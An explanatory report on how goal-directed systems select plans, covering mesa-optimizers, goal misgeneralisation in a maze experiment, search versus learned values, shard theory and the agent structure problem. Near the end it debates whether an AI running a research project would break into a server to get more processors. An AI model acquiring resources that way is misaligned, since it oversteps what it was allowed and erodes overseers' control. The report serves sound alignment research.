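# How goal-directed systems select their plans, and how their selection criteria can be identified

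## What a selection criterion is

A selection criterion is whatever a goal-directed system uses to tell better actions from worse ones. A thermostat's criterion is its set temperature, and a chess program's is the function that scores positions. Animals, people and some trained neural networks presumably have criteria too, but nobody wrote theirs down, and they are much harder to identify. Cognitive scientists study these criteria to explain purposeful behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also have a practical worry, because a system that learns acquires its criterion during training and may acquire one that its designers did not intend.

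A system's target outcome is the state of the world that its actions tend to bring about. Some systems bring theirs about in many different environments, which gives us reason to think they have a selection criterion. No fixed series of actions could succeed in all of those environments. The turns that take a mouse to the cheese in one maze take it into a dead end in the next, so a mouse that finds the cheese in both must adjust its turns to the maze. The reference page *Agent* argues the same for agents in general. Such a system needs information about its target outcome as well as its surroundings. *Internal target information for AI oversight*, a short essay on supervising AI systems, gives the example of a thermostat, which cannot select between heating and cooling, even with a correct reading of the room's temperature, unless it also contains some information about the target temperature.

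The argument needs a qualification, because a rule that contains nothing about the target sometimes succeeds. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay on whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internals, gives the example of a mouse that follows the left wall of a maze. If the maze has no loops, the mouse eventually reaches the end, but it cannot go straight there every time.

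A system's action-selection mechanism is the internal process that chooses its actions or plans. Its selection criterion, also called its internal objective, is the standard this mechanism uses to pick out actions that lead to the target outcome. *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* similarly defines an internal objective as the information about the target that lets the mechanism distinguish actions that lead to it from actions that do not. Under either definition, the mechanism may compare many options explicitly, apply a rule of thumb, or do some of each.

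The simplest case is a thermostat. The one in *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* turns on the radiator when the room temperature $T$ is at or below the set temperature $T^*$, and the air conditioning when $T > T^*$. Its criterion is the stored constant $T^*$. Even here, the criterion may be hard to find. Suppose a tiny neural network implements the thermostat. One unit computes how far the room is below 20 degrees, another computes how far it is above, and the larger result decides the action. The number 20 is a constant in each unit. Multiplying every weight and constant that feeds the two units by 3, and dividing the weights that lead out of them by 3, leaves the network's behavior unchanged but turns the constant into 60. So the criterion lies in how the network maps temperatures to actions, rather than in any one number in the network.

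A chess engine searches many possible continuations and uses an evaluation function to score the position each one leads to. That function is its selection criterion, and it differs from the target outcome, which is winning. From most positions the engine cannot calculate to the end of the game, so the function scores features that usually go along with winning, such as the balance of pieces.

Some objects reliably produce an outcome without having a selection criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no process that picks one action over another. A person did the selecting earlier, by searching through possible designs for one that worked.

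### The usual parts and the basic terms

Goal-directed systems are commonly described as having a world model, a planning process and a representation of the system's preferences. The planning process generates candidate actions, the world model predicts the outcome of each, the preferences rank those outcomes, and the system takes the action whose predicted outcome ranks highest. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* adopts this description as a working hypothesis but leaves open whether everything that performs well is built this way.

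In a system with this design, the criterion is easy to locate. *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* describes a hypothetical maze planner that simulates every sequence of moves up to some length and gives each resulting state the value $-(|m_x - s_x| + |m_y - s_y|)$, where $(m_x, m_y)$ is the position of the mouse and $(s_x, s_y)$ is the position of a yellow star. The highest possible value is 0, when the mouse is on the star. Replacing the star's coordinates with those of a red gem makes the planner go to the gem instead, without changing its knowledge of the maze.

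The parts of a real system may not be cleanly separable. *Agent* allows that a world model can be mixed up with the planning strategy. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and question the usual division between a descriptive part, which represents how things are, and a prescriptive part, which represents how desirable they are. They propose that both arise together from the goal, because the goal determines which experiences count as equivalent. A mouse that cares only about cheese might not need to distinguish between two corridors that lead to it equally well, so its map would leave the distinction out. If this is right about some system, that system has no goal-independent map with a separate criterion attached. The definition of a selection criterion would still apply, since it mentions only what the criterion does, but a search for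 a self-contained "goal module" could fail even if the system has a definite goal.

Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. A lookup table and a planner can have the same policy, because the term doesn't specify how the system chooses its actions. A plan is a sequence of actions that a system considers or carries out as a whole. A reward function assigns a number to each state or step, either to train a policy or to describe what the policy pursues. A value function estimates the total future reward from a state or an action, usually with later rewards discounted. If reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and each step of delay multiplies a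 reward by 0.9, then the prospect of reaching cheese three steps away has a value of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The value rises along the route to the cheese, so it can serve as a selection criterion at every junction, whereas the reward is 0 on nearly every square and can't guide a mouse in the middle of the maze.

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that numerical rewards have no meaning by themselves. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express. They draw on von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result in utility theory that doubling every utility and then adding five leaves the preferences unchanged.

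There are also preferences that ordinary reward functions cannot express. Abel and Ho restate a theorem about this that Abel and other colleagues published in 2021. In any finite environment of the standard kind, there is at least one way to divide the available policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones such that no reward function that depends only on the current state gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. For example, suppose a mouse always passes two junctions, and the acceptable policies are those that turn the same way at both. The reward for a turn depends only on the junction and the turn, so the value of a policy is the sum of two separate terms. The values of left-left and right-right then add up to the same total as the values of left-right and right-left, so the two acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than the two unacceptable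 ones. Describing a system's criterion as a reward function of this kind therefore rules out some criteria before the system is examined.

Abel and Ho use the word "goal" more narrowly than "selection criterion". They hold that goals control behaviour rationally, whereas a desire may have no effect on behaviour and a habit may persist after it stops serving any purpose. Goals also combine with each other and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Behaviours do not combine in this way. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat has one route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. If the two routes were averaged, the rat might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. Predicting what the rat would do if it wanted all three requires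 combining the goals and working out a new route. This is a good reason to want to know a system's criterion as well as its record of behaviour.

### The criterion of training and the criterion of the policy

When a system learns, the learning algorithm selects a policy, and the policy then selects actions. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer, and its criterion for choosing between possible systems the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected total reward. They call a learned system a mesa-optimizer only if it searches internally through options using an explicitly represented criterion for choosing between outputs, which they call the mesa-objective. A learned thermostat would therefore have a selection criterion but no mesa-objective.

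Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the learned policy is the best possible one by its own objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ the policy they produce, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. In the top line, training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective appears only in the bottom line. It affects the score only through the behaviour it produces, so any two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training get the same score.

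This already allows the two criteria to differ. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. A system that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward in the training data shows that it comes from the lamp, but selection by output does not use this information.

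When several criteria score equally well in training, the learning algorithm's biases determine which one the system learns. Hubinger and colleagues expect these biases to favour proxies, which are quantities that correlate with the base objective in training and are simpler to represent or quicker to compute. Their example is evolution, which selects roughly for reproductive success but produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain makes this calculation unnecessary. They present evolution as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. The analogy is weak evidence about neural networks, so support for the claim about networks has to come from experiments on them.

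### The mouse and the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues built such an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The rest of this report uses the experiment as its running example. They used the maze game from Procgen, a collection of arcade-like games with automatically generated levels. A neural network receives an image of the maze, moves a mouse, and earns reward when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. The original game places the cheese at random. They changed this so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, while the walls still varied from maze to maze.

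One reward function gives 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, and another gives 1 when it reaches the top-right corner. In the training mazes the cheese is always in that corner, so every policy gets the same reward under both functions. Further training on the same mazes therefore cannot favour "go to the cheese" over "go to the corner", however long it lasts. The problem was the choice of mazes, since the reward function did reward what the designers wanted.

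The two criteria lead to different behaviour only under a distribution shift, that is, when the situations a system meets differ from those in which it was trained or observed. If the cheese is in the bottom-left corner, for example, the mouse must choose between going to the cheese and going to the top right. In the experiment, the mouse ignored the relocated cheese and navigated competently to the top right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: after the shift, a system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A mouse that bumped into walls and got nowhere would not be an example, because it would have failed to keep its skills.

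Langosco and colleagues call the goal that the mouse appears to pursue its behavioural objective. This is a description fitted to the mouse's behaviour from outside, so it can differ from the selection criterion. For example, a network that had learned something like "prefer paths that lead up and to the right" might end up in the same corner on most of the mazes that anyone tried.

### Three directions of inference

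To work out a system's selection criterion from the outside, one needs to hold other things fixed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) relates three things: a policy, a goal and a world model, defined there as an approximation of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under each action. Given any two of these, one can try to recover the third.

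One can compute a policy from a world model and a goal, which is called planning. For example, a mouse with a map of a maze and the position of the cheese can work out a route. One can also infer a goal from a policy and a world model, which is called inverse reinforcement learning or inverse planning. An observer who has the map and sees the mouse repeatedly turn towards the top right can infer what it might be after. Finally, one can infer a world model from a policy and a goal. If a mouse is known to be after the cheese and is good at getting it, but takes the long way round, the short passage is probably blocked. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals.

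Richens and colleagues note that a reward function can be fully determined only from optimal behaviour in several environments. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, for example, watching an agent in a thousand of them is no better than watching it in one for telling whether it is pursuing the cheese or the corner. Richens and colleagues likewise find that determining the full world model from a policy requires behaviour under several goals.

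Each direction also assumes two things, and a mistake in either carries over into the answer. The world model is the easier one to get wrong, because an observer tends to use the true map instead of the system's own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent in a grid world may fail to reach its goal and still act sensibly given its faulty picture of the grid. If a mouse walks into a dead end and stops, that one walk doesn't show whether it wanted to be there or had the wrong map.

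## How a policy can turn a criterion into action

Two mice can share a criterion and still choose their steps in different ways. One might simulate several routes to the cheese and compare them, while the other has learned how promising each turn is and takes the best one without looking further ahead. The difference hardly shows in familiar mazes, but it matters when the maze changes or when someone wants to give the mouse a different target.

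### Explicit search

A system that searches simulates candidate plans from the current state with its world model and scores them with its criterion. It then carries out the highest-scoring plan, or takes only the first step of that plan and searches again. The simplest case is the hypothetical maze planner that simulates every sequence of moves up to some length.

Simulating everything soon becomes impossible. Twenty two-way junctions give $2^{20}$, or about a million, different routes. Practical search therefore concentrates on promising branches. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. At each position $s$ in the tree, the simulation follows the action $a$ with the highest value of

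$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the earlier simulations that took action $a$. $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, and $N(s)$ is the total for all actions at that position. $P(s,a)$ is a prior, the probability that a neural network gives the action before any search. The second term is an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant $c$. It is larger for actions with a higher prior and shrinks as simulations of an action accumulate.

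Suppose a mouse uses this rule with $c = 1$ and has run 16 simulations from a junction, 14 to the right and 2 to the left. The average values are 0.6 for right and 0.5 for left, and the priors are 0.75 and 0.25. Then

$$\text{right: } 0.6 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{4}{15} = 0.80 \qquad \text{left: } 0.5 + 0.25 \times \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.83$$

The next simulation goes left, although right has the higher average. If it reaches a dead end and returns a value of 0.2, the average for left falls to 0.4 and its total to about 0.66, so the simulation after that goes right. After the last simulation, the program normally plays the move it has simulated most often.

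Search can fail when the world model is wrong, since the best-scoring route may run through a wall that is missing from the mouse's map. The criterion can also be wrong, and the more plans a system compares, the more likely it is to choose one that the criterion overrates.

The criterion is easy to locate in handwritten search, but it may not be in search that a network has learned. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) say they are still confused about what learned search would look like. One difficulty is that efficient search need not list complete plans. People often search over constraints instead. A chess player looks for threats that any good move must deal with, and a traveller planning a long trip will probably need a flight almost wherever they are going. In the maze with 20 junctions, suppose that every successful route passes through a doorway after the tenth.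 The mouse can then search separately for a route to the doorway and a route onward from it, which means 1,024 candidates for each half instead of about a million for the whole. *Searching for Search* points out that someone who looked inside such a system for complete candidate plans could miss the search altogether.

### Learned values without look-ahead

A system can also learn in advance how good each action is in each state, and then simply take the best one:

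$$a = \arg\max_{a} Q(s,a)$$

In this case the system learns $Q$ from past rewards rather than from simulations run when it has to choose. It compares single actions and needs no world model when it acts. Choosing takes little computation because the learning algorithm has already estimated $Q$.

The weakness is that the stored values go out of date. Suppose a mouse has learned a value for every turn in one familiar maze, using the earlier discount of 0.9 per step. The cheese is three steps away through a corridor, valued at $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and seven steps away by a detour, valued at $0.9^7 \approx 0.478$. If someone then blocks the corridor, the mouse walks into the block and stays where it is. Under Q-learning, a standard rule for learning such values, an unrewarded step moves the stored value part of the way towards 0.9 times the best value available from the square where the mouse ends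 up. If it moves halfway, each bump multiplies the corridor's value by 0.95, and the mouse bumps into the block nine times before that value falls below the detour's. If the mouse has stopped learning, it never takes the detour.

A neural network that estimates values from an image of the whole maze may give sensible values for a new layout if it resembles the layouts in training. But nothing checks these estimates by working out where steps through the maze would lead.

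### Heuristics and reflexes

Some policies contain only rules that link features of the situation to actions, with no plans or values. For example, a mouse might add up points for each direction. An open square above adds 2 points to "up", and an open square to the right adds 2 points to "right". The direction back to the previous square loses 1 point. A yellow patch within three squares adds 3 points to its direction.

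In some mazes this mouse reliably reaches the top-right corner, although none of its rules refers to that corner. The criterion lies in the rules taken together, so someone who wanted to send the mouse elsewhere would have to change several of them. The rules also fail abruptly at dead ends. At the top of one, the only exit is down, so the mouse steps down. Now "up" has $2 - 1 = 1$ point and "down" has none, so the mouse steps up again and keeps moving between the two squares.

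Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss how such policies relate to planning in the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*. Gillen describes a spectrum from programs that repeat a memorised series of actions to programs that work backwards from the desired outcome to each action. In between, systems memorise increasingly abstract patterns, which cover more new situations. MacDermott adds that one system can be at several points on the spectrum; for example, it might choose chess moves by looking ahead but repeat jokes it has heard without considering their effect.

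### Three mice in a changed maze

Suppose that in every training maze the cheese is in the top-right corner and steps up and to the right always lead there without dead ends. A mouse that searches, a mouse that follows learned values and a mouse that follows the point rules will then all take equally short routes and earn the same reward. They can come apart when the maze changes:

| How the mouse selects actions | The cheese moves away from the corner | The usual path is blocked |
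|---|---|---|
| Search | Goes to the cheese if its criterion is cheese, and to the corner if its criterion is the corner | Takes a detour at the first attempt, if its world model includes the block |
| Learned values | Probably goes to the corner, where its past rewards were | Repeats the blocked step until it relearns, unless its values already suit the new layout |
| Point rules | Goes to the corner, unless it passes within three squares of the cheese | May get stuck if the detour leads down or to the left |

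The prediction for learned values is the least certain because the yellow patch and the corner always coincide in training, so the network could have learned to assign high values to either.

Moving the cheese mainly tests what the criterion is and provides little evidence about how the mouse applies it. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained went to the top-right corner and ignored the relocated cheese, which any of the three mechanisms could produce. Blocking a path tests the mechanism better, though a value network with enough varied training could also pass.

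### Criteria that depend on the context

The criterion may vary with the situation. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed this about people in their shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, so that they have more influence in similar situations. The result is a shard, an influence on decisions that certain contexts activate. On this view, a person's values are a collection of shards.

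A shard may be as simple as a reflex, but it can also direct planning. For example, a mouse might plan a route to the cheese whenever the cheese is within five squares, and otherwise plan a route to the corner. It would find its way round new obstacles in either case, so it is a competent planner, though its target changes. One could combine its two criteria into one, "cheese if near, otherwise corner". This fits the behaviour perfectly, but it gets longer with every context that affects the mouse's choice of target.

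This arrangement fails at the boundary between contexts. Suppose the cheese is four squares away, but the only route to it first takes the mouse seven squares away from it. The mouse sets off, gets too far from the cheese, turns towards the corner, comes near the cheese again and sets off once more. An agent that could notice this wasted effort would have a reason to settle on one target. This gives some support to Gillen's claim that context-dependent goals are unstable once a system reflects on them.

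### Criteria that do not maximise

A criterion can also set a range of acceptable results, instead of ranking every result above or below every other. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design a planner of this kind. Its user names some quantities and a set of acceptable expected totals, the aspiration set. In one of their examples the task is to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each. With $o$ oranges, $a$ apples and a total cost $c$, the aspiration set is

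$$\{(o,a,c) : o,a \ge 0;\; c \le o + a = 10\}$$

A basket that costs ten euros meets this criterion just as well as one that costs six.

With a single quantity, the set is an interval. The planner works backwards from the end of the task to find which expected totals are still possible after each action. It gives each action a target within its possible range, then chooses among the actions with probabilities that keep the overall expected total inside the interval. After acting, it updates the target and repeats the process.

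Suppose a mouse must collect between 4 and 5 crumbs on average. The left corridor allows any expected total from 0 to 3, and the right corridor any from 6 to 10. Neither corridor alone meets the target, but the mouse can choose between them with equal probability, aiming for 3 crumbs on the left or 6 on the right, which gives an average of 4.5. This method guarantees only the average, so it is possible that no run ends with 4 or 5 crumbs.

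Many policies can usually satisfy an interval, whereas few maximise a total. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to add secondary criteria, especially ones meant to keep a system's behaviour conservative, because a system that maximises an imperfect measure often takes extreme actions. Secondary criteria must also be chosen carefully. For example, a mouse might have to collect 6 crumbs in five steps, taking at most 2 per step. If it always makes the smallest effort that keeps 6 within reach, it does nothing for two steps and then has to work at full speed for the remaining three.

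Dima and colleagues compare their planner with two other designs. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few per cent of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected return. A decision transformer aims for a particular expected return. Both measure success with a single number, which makes tasks like the fruit purchase harder to express. The planner's guarantee requires a correct world model and a finite environment in which no state recurs. It would therefore not cover a mouse that can walk back to where it started, unless the state includes the time.

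### Whether there is one criterion to redirect

Replacing one pair of coordinates was enough to send the hypothetical maze planner to a different object. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a similar change to a trained AI system. Researchers would find the system's search process and its internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, then make that concept the search's target. This would remove the gap between the training objective and the objective the system learns, although people would still have to choose a good target. The proposal assumes that the system has a suitable concept and that training produces a general-purpose search that takes its target as an input.

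The main argument for such a search is that hard problems break down into subproblems. A mouse that must reach a doorway before it can reach the cheese has two targets, and one search procedure that accepts any target can handle both. *Searching for Search* makes this argument even for systems trained on a single final target. It also notes that search can be compact, since a program that looks ahead in chess may be far shorter than a book of the openings it would find.

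However, search takes a lot of computation. The same essay points out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers and cannot send information back to earlier layers while computing one output. If a search needs its evaluation step ten times in succession, the network has to learn that step separately in different layers. This objection is weaker when a model writes out its reasoning, because the model passes the text so far through the same layers again for each new word. Gillen describes this as another algorithm running on top of the language model, one that may generalise differently.

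Rohin Shah, commenting on Wentworth's essay, argues that a system cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans and so might compare ten, or a million. Most of the selection would then happen when the system generates its candidates. If each bit of selection halves the number of options, narrowing $10^{100}$ plans to one takes about 332 bits, and choosing the best of a million supplies only 20. If the other 312 come from habits that suit the old target, changing the final comparison will have little effect.

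Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess engine whose search relies on specialised knowledge of how to win. Someone could change its target to keeping as many pawns as possible, but much of that knowledge would become useless. Shah raises a similar objection in a separate exchange, and Wentworth replies that some shortcuts depend on the environment but not on the target. For example, the straight-line distance between two points in a maze ignores the walls, but it is a useful guide whichever point is the target.

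How quickly a planner adapts to a new criterion depends on the kind of shortcut it uses. Suppose a mouse uses the tree-search rule and has a prior of 0.99 for right and 0.01 for left, because the reward was always to the right in training. Someone then changes its criterion so that only the left branch has any value. With $c = 1$ and untried actions starting at a value of 0, the mouse runs nearly a hundred simulations to the right before it first tries the left. If it can run only fifty, it never considers the action that would satisfy its new criterion. A mouse guided by straight-line distance would adjust at once, because it can recalculate the distance for any target.

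Shah also asks which search one would redirect if a system calls its search many times for different subgoals. Wentworth answers that only the outermost call needs to change. He thinks this would work even on a person, if we could edit brains, because people already take on very varied tasks at work. He concedes that most people rarely use this flexibility and act mainly from habit. Shah grants that the design is plausible but still expects trained systems to depend more on knowledge specific to their training. Shard theory suggests that the outermost target may itself be the product of many influences, each active in different contexts, in which case there would be no single setting to change. But the theory would need to explain how those influences combine when a task takes months and passes through many contexts.

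Gillen and MacDermott disagree about such a case, an AI system that can complete a six-month research project. MacDermott thinks the system could choose its experiments well but never consider breaking into a server for more processors, even if it knew how, because it has learned to combine humanlike research tactics and breaking into servers is not one of them. Gillen replies that research constantly requires a system to notice what it lacks and find a way to get it. In Gillen's view, a system that has learned this pattern well enough to make new discoveries should apply it to processors too, since parts of the project would be further from its training than the break-in. MacDermott admits he has no refutation.

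MacDermott and Gillen also disagree about what training for a particular research style would change. MacDermott expects it to change which strategies the system considers, but not the criterion it uses to judge them. Gillen thinks that in that case a capable system would notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas and correct for this, whereas a style that had become part of its goal would persist. So they disagree about whether a learned restriction would survive when it gets in the way of the task, which can be observed.

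Neither side has shown what trained networks do, and the term "search" may be too vague to settle the question. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a later reply to NicholasKees and janus, concludes that trying to find search inside networks may involve too many conceptual problems to be worth pursuing. Experiments can still test narrower claims, such as whether a network represents the square it will reach in several moves, and whether changing that representation changes its route.

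## What reliable success implies about internal structure

The agent structure problem is the question of whether any system that reliably brings about an outcome in enough different environments must contain a world model, a planning process and a selection criterion. If so, researchers could infer from a trained network's success that it contains something like search, as well as looking for search inside it directly. Scott Garrabrant raised the question in 2019, and John Wentworth stated a more definite version in 2022. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" because nobody has yet defined its terms precisely enough to prove or refute it.

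In this debate, a system's behaviour is the output it gives for each input, and its structure is the process that produces the output. *Behavior versus structure* points out that $x + x$ and $2x$ have the same behaviour but different structures. The same is true of the many algorithms for sorting a list. We only ever observe a system on some of its possible inputs, and its structure determines what it does on the rest. If we knew what it does on every possible input, we would learn nothing more about its behaviour from its structure.

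Wentworth's version of the conjecture is that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Wentworth wants the search process to be a separable part that takes in a goal and outputs a plan, but otherwise exchanges almost no information with the rest of the system. Proving only that the system behaves as if it searched would not establish the conjecture.

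Reliable success doesn't by itself guarantee that an agent has a world model separate from its planning process. Suppose one agent fits a world model to its observations and then improves a plan against that model, both by many small adjustments. In reply to Wentworth, a critic described a second agent that adjusts its plan against freshly sampled world models and never stores one. The second agent should arrive at the same plan, though with more computation, and someone who read its code might be unable to say which part was the world model. A limit on computation might guarantee separate parts if the design that needs the least computation keeps them separate, but nobody has shown that it does.

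### A statement one could try to prove

Alex Altair's 2024 essay *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sets out what a theorem might look like. It starts with a class of environments, such as mazes, and a class of policies. At each step the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and outputs an action. The environment then changes state and produces the next observation.

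After each policy $\pi$ has run for $t$ steps in every environment, a performance measure, $\mathrm{perf}(\pi,t)$, gives it a single number for how well it has done across all of them. For the mouse, this could be the share of mazes in which it has reached the cheese. Using an average like this also requires deciding how much weight each maze gets.

The next step is to discard the policies that perform badly or take too long to describe. If $\mathrm{perf}^*(t)$ is the ideal performance, $\delta$ the largest acceptable shortfall from it and $n$ the greatest acceptable description length, the policies that remain are

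$$\Pi(t,\delta,n) = \{\pi : \mathrm{perf}^*(t) - \mathrm{perf}(\pi,t) \le \delta,\;\; \mathrm{len}(\pi) \le n\}$$

Altair uses the shortfall because raw performance has a maximum. With two possible actions there are only $2^t$ action sequences of length $t$, so a threshold that kept rising would eventually exclude every policy. The limit on program length must also be high enough to allow at least one genuine agent, since a very short program can't do much.

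Finally, a function $\mathrm{struct}(\pi)$ measures how agent-like the policy's structure is, from 0 for a look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent. One would like to find a function $\epsilon$ such that every remaining policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \epsilon(t,\delta,n)$$

and such that $\epsilon$ approaches 0 as $t$ grows and $\delta$ shrinks to 0. If $\epsilon$ came to 0.1 for a particular network, its degree of structure would be at least 0.9, and nobody would have to look inside to know this. The inequality is trivially true when $\epsilon = 1$, so all of its content lies in how fast $\epsilon$ falls.

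This is not yet a theorem, or even a precise conjecture, because Altair leaves the main functions undefined. The function $\mathrm{struct}$ is probably the hardest to define, because a single number may not suit a system that plans in some tasks and imitates in others, a possibility MacDermott raised in *Context-dependent consequentialism*. The limit could also be false, since some family of policies might reach perfect performance with no agent structure. Altair would find a proof of that equally exciting.

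### Why the policy must be short and the environments varied

The length limit is there to exclude look-up tables. For any policy that performs well over a fixed number of steps, one can write a table that lists every possible sequence of observations beside the action that the policy would take. The table performs just as well and has no interesting structure. But it is very long. With binary observations there are $2^k$ possible sequences of length $k$, so a complete table for $t$ steps has

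$$2 + 4 + \dots + 2^t = 2^{t+1} - 2$$

rows. That makes about 2.1 million rows for 20 steps and about 2.1 billion for 30.

A neural network with a trillion 16-bit parameters could store a table of this kind that lists one binary action for every sequence of up to 42 binary observations. Language has far more possibilities at each step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are $10^{15}$ texts of just three pieces, which is more rows than the network has bits. A language model that responds sensibly to longer texts must therefore have compressed its behaviour somehow, and the conjecture is about what the compressed form looks like.

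The length limit does little to rule out a lookup table if the class of environments is small, because the table can omit sequences that never occur. If nothing in the mazes happens by chance, a fixed policy produces only one sequence of observations in each maze. A table for a thousand mazes and 30 steps then needs at most 30,000 rows instead of 2.1 billion.

Variety is also needed to exclude short policies that work only because the tasks share a special feature. The mouse that follows the left wall uses such a policy, which solves every maze without loops. If the class also includes mazes in which the cheese lies between two free-standing blocks of wall, a mouse that starts at the outer wall can circle the blocks forever without reaching the cheese. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about the thermostat, which controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it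 stay the same. If someone swapped the wires to the radiator and the air conditioning, the thermostat would cool a cold room. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to keep track of what each mechanism does.

A mouse that succeeds in many varied mazes may still not be planning. It could drop a crumb in each corridor it enters, prefer corridors without crumbs, and retrace its steps when there are none left. It would eventually cover any finite maze without predicting anything. If the performance measure only records whether the mouse reaches the cheese, this mouse scores as well as one that plans a direct route, so the measure must also count steps to distinguish them.

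### A first result about policies

Winter Cross, a fellow at Dovetail, proved a modest result of the desired kind in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*. Cross considers a series of ever larger environments, each containing the previous one. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all pairs of starting state and goal. The policy's robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environments get larger.

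In Cross's proof, a look-up table has finitely many entries and takes one default action everywhere else. Suppose the default is "up", the table succeeds in all 1,000 combinations it covers, and always going up succeeds in 5 per cent of the others. In an environment with 10,000 combinations, the table succeeds in $1{,}000 + 450 = 1{,}450$ of them, or 14.5 per cent. With a million combinations, it succeeds in 50,950, or about 5.1 per cent. As the number of combinations grows, the table's robustness approaches that of a policy that always goes up.

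A policy that is more robust than every such constant policy therefore can't be a look-up table. It must take each of at least two actions for infinitely many inputs, whereas a table does this only with its default action. Cross assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. If the automaton takes the same action for infinitely many inputs, some of those inputs must have more symbols than the automaton has states, and it must return to an earlier state while reading them. So the automaton contains loops, which let it treat infinitely many inputs alike.

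We can therefore infer some structure from performance alone, but that structure is very simple. A mouse that turns left when its latest observation is 1 and right when it is 0 has such loops, even though it acts purely by reflex. Cross accepts that the result is far from agent structure and suggests extending it to more powerful kinds of machine or adding assumptions about the environment. Stronger theorems exist for the world model, which is one part of the conjectured structure. Richens and colleagues proved one, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), also from Dovetail, extends it to partly random policies and environments that the agent can only partly observe.

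### The argument from novel obstacles

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett made a less formal argument in 2024, starting from the work that people want AI systems to do, such as research projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can write out the steps of such a project in advance, so people have to specify it by its outcome, such as a treatment that removes all of a patient's cancer cells and does no other harm. Many of the obstacles will be new. For example, scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate integrals too complicated to calculate directly.

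A system that can complete such a project can't have memorised a strategy for every obstacle, because there are too many and some may be unlike anything in its training. Gillen and Barnett infer that it must work out strategies as it meets the obstacles, which requires a way to recognise actions that lead to success. They conclude that its behaviour will be well described as choosing actions for their outcomes, and they call such behaviour approximately consequentialist.

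They define a purely consequentialist goal as one whose achievement depends on the system's actions only through later states of the world:

$$I(a_{0..t};\, g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $a_{0..t}$ are the early actions, $s_{t..t+k}$ is a short series of later states, and $g$ is the goal. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one quantity by knowing another, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. If a mouse's goal is to be at the cheese, then once we know where it ended up, we learn almost nothing more about whether it succeeded by knowing its route. But whether it obeyed the rule "never step on a red tile" depends on the route. Gillen and Barnett call such a rule a constraint and allow that a system may have constraints as well as goals. They also don't require the system to be perfect. For example, a walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from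 a fall.

Their conclusion is about behaviour, and they expect the internal structure of a trained system to be messy. But the step about recognising actions that lead to success concerns internal structure, and it is close to the definition of a selection criterion. If the argument works, it supports the existence of a criterion in some form, but it does not establish that the criterion is explicit or separate from the system's world model.

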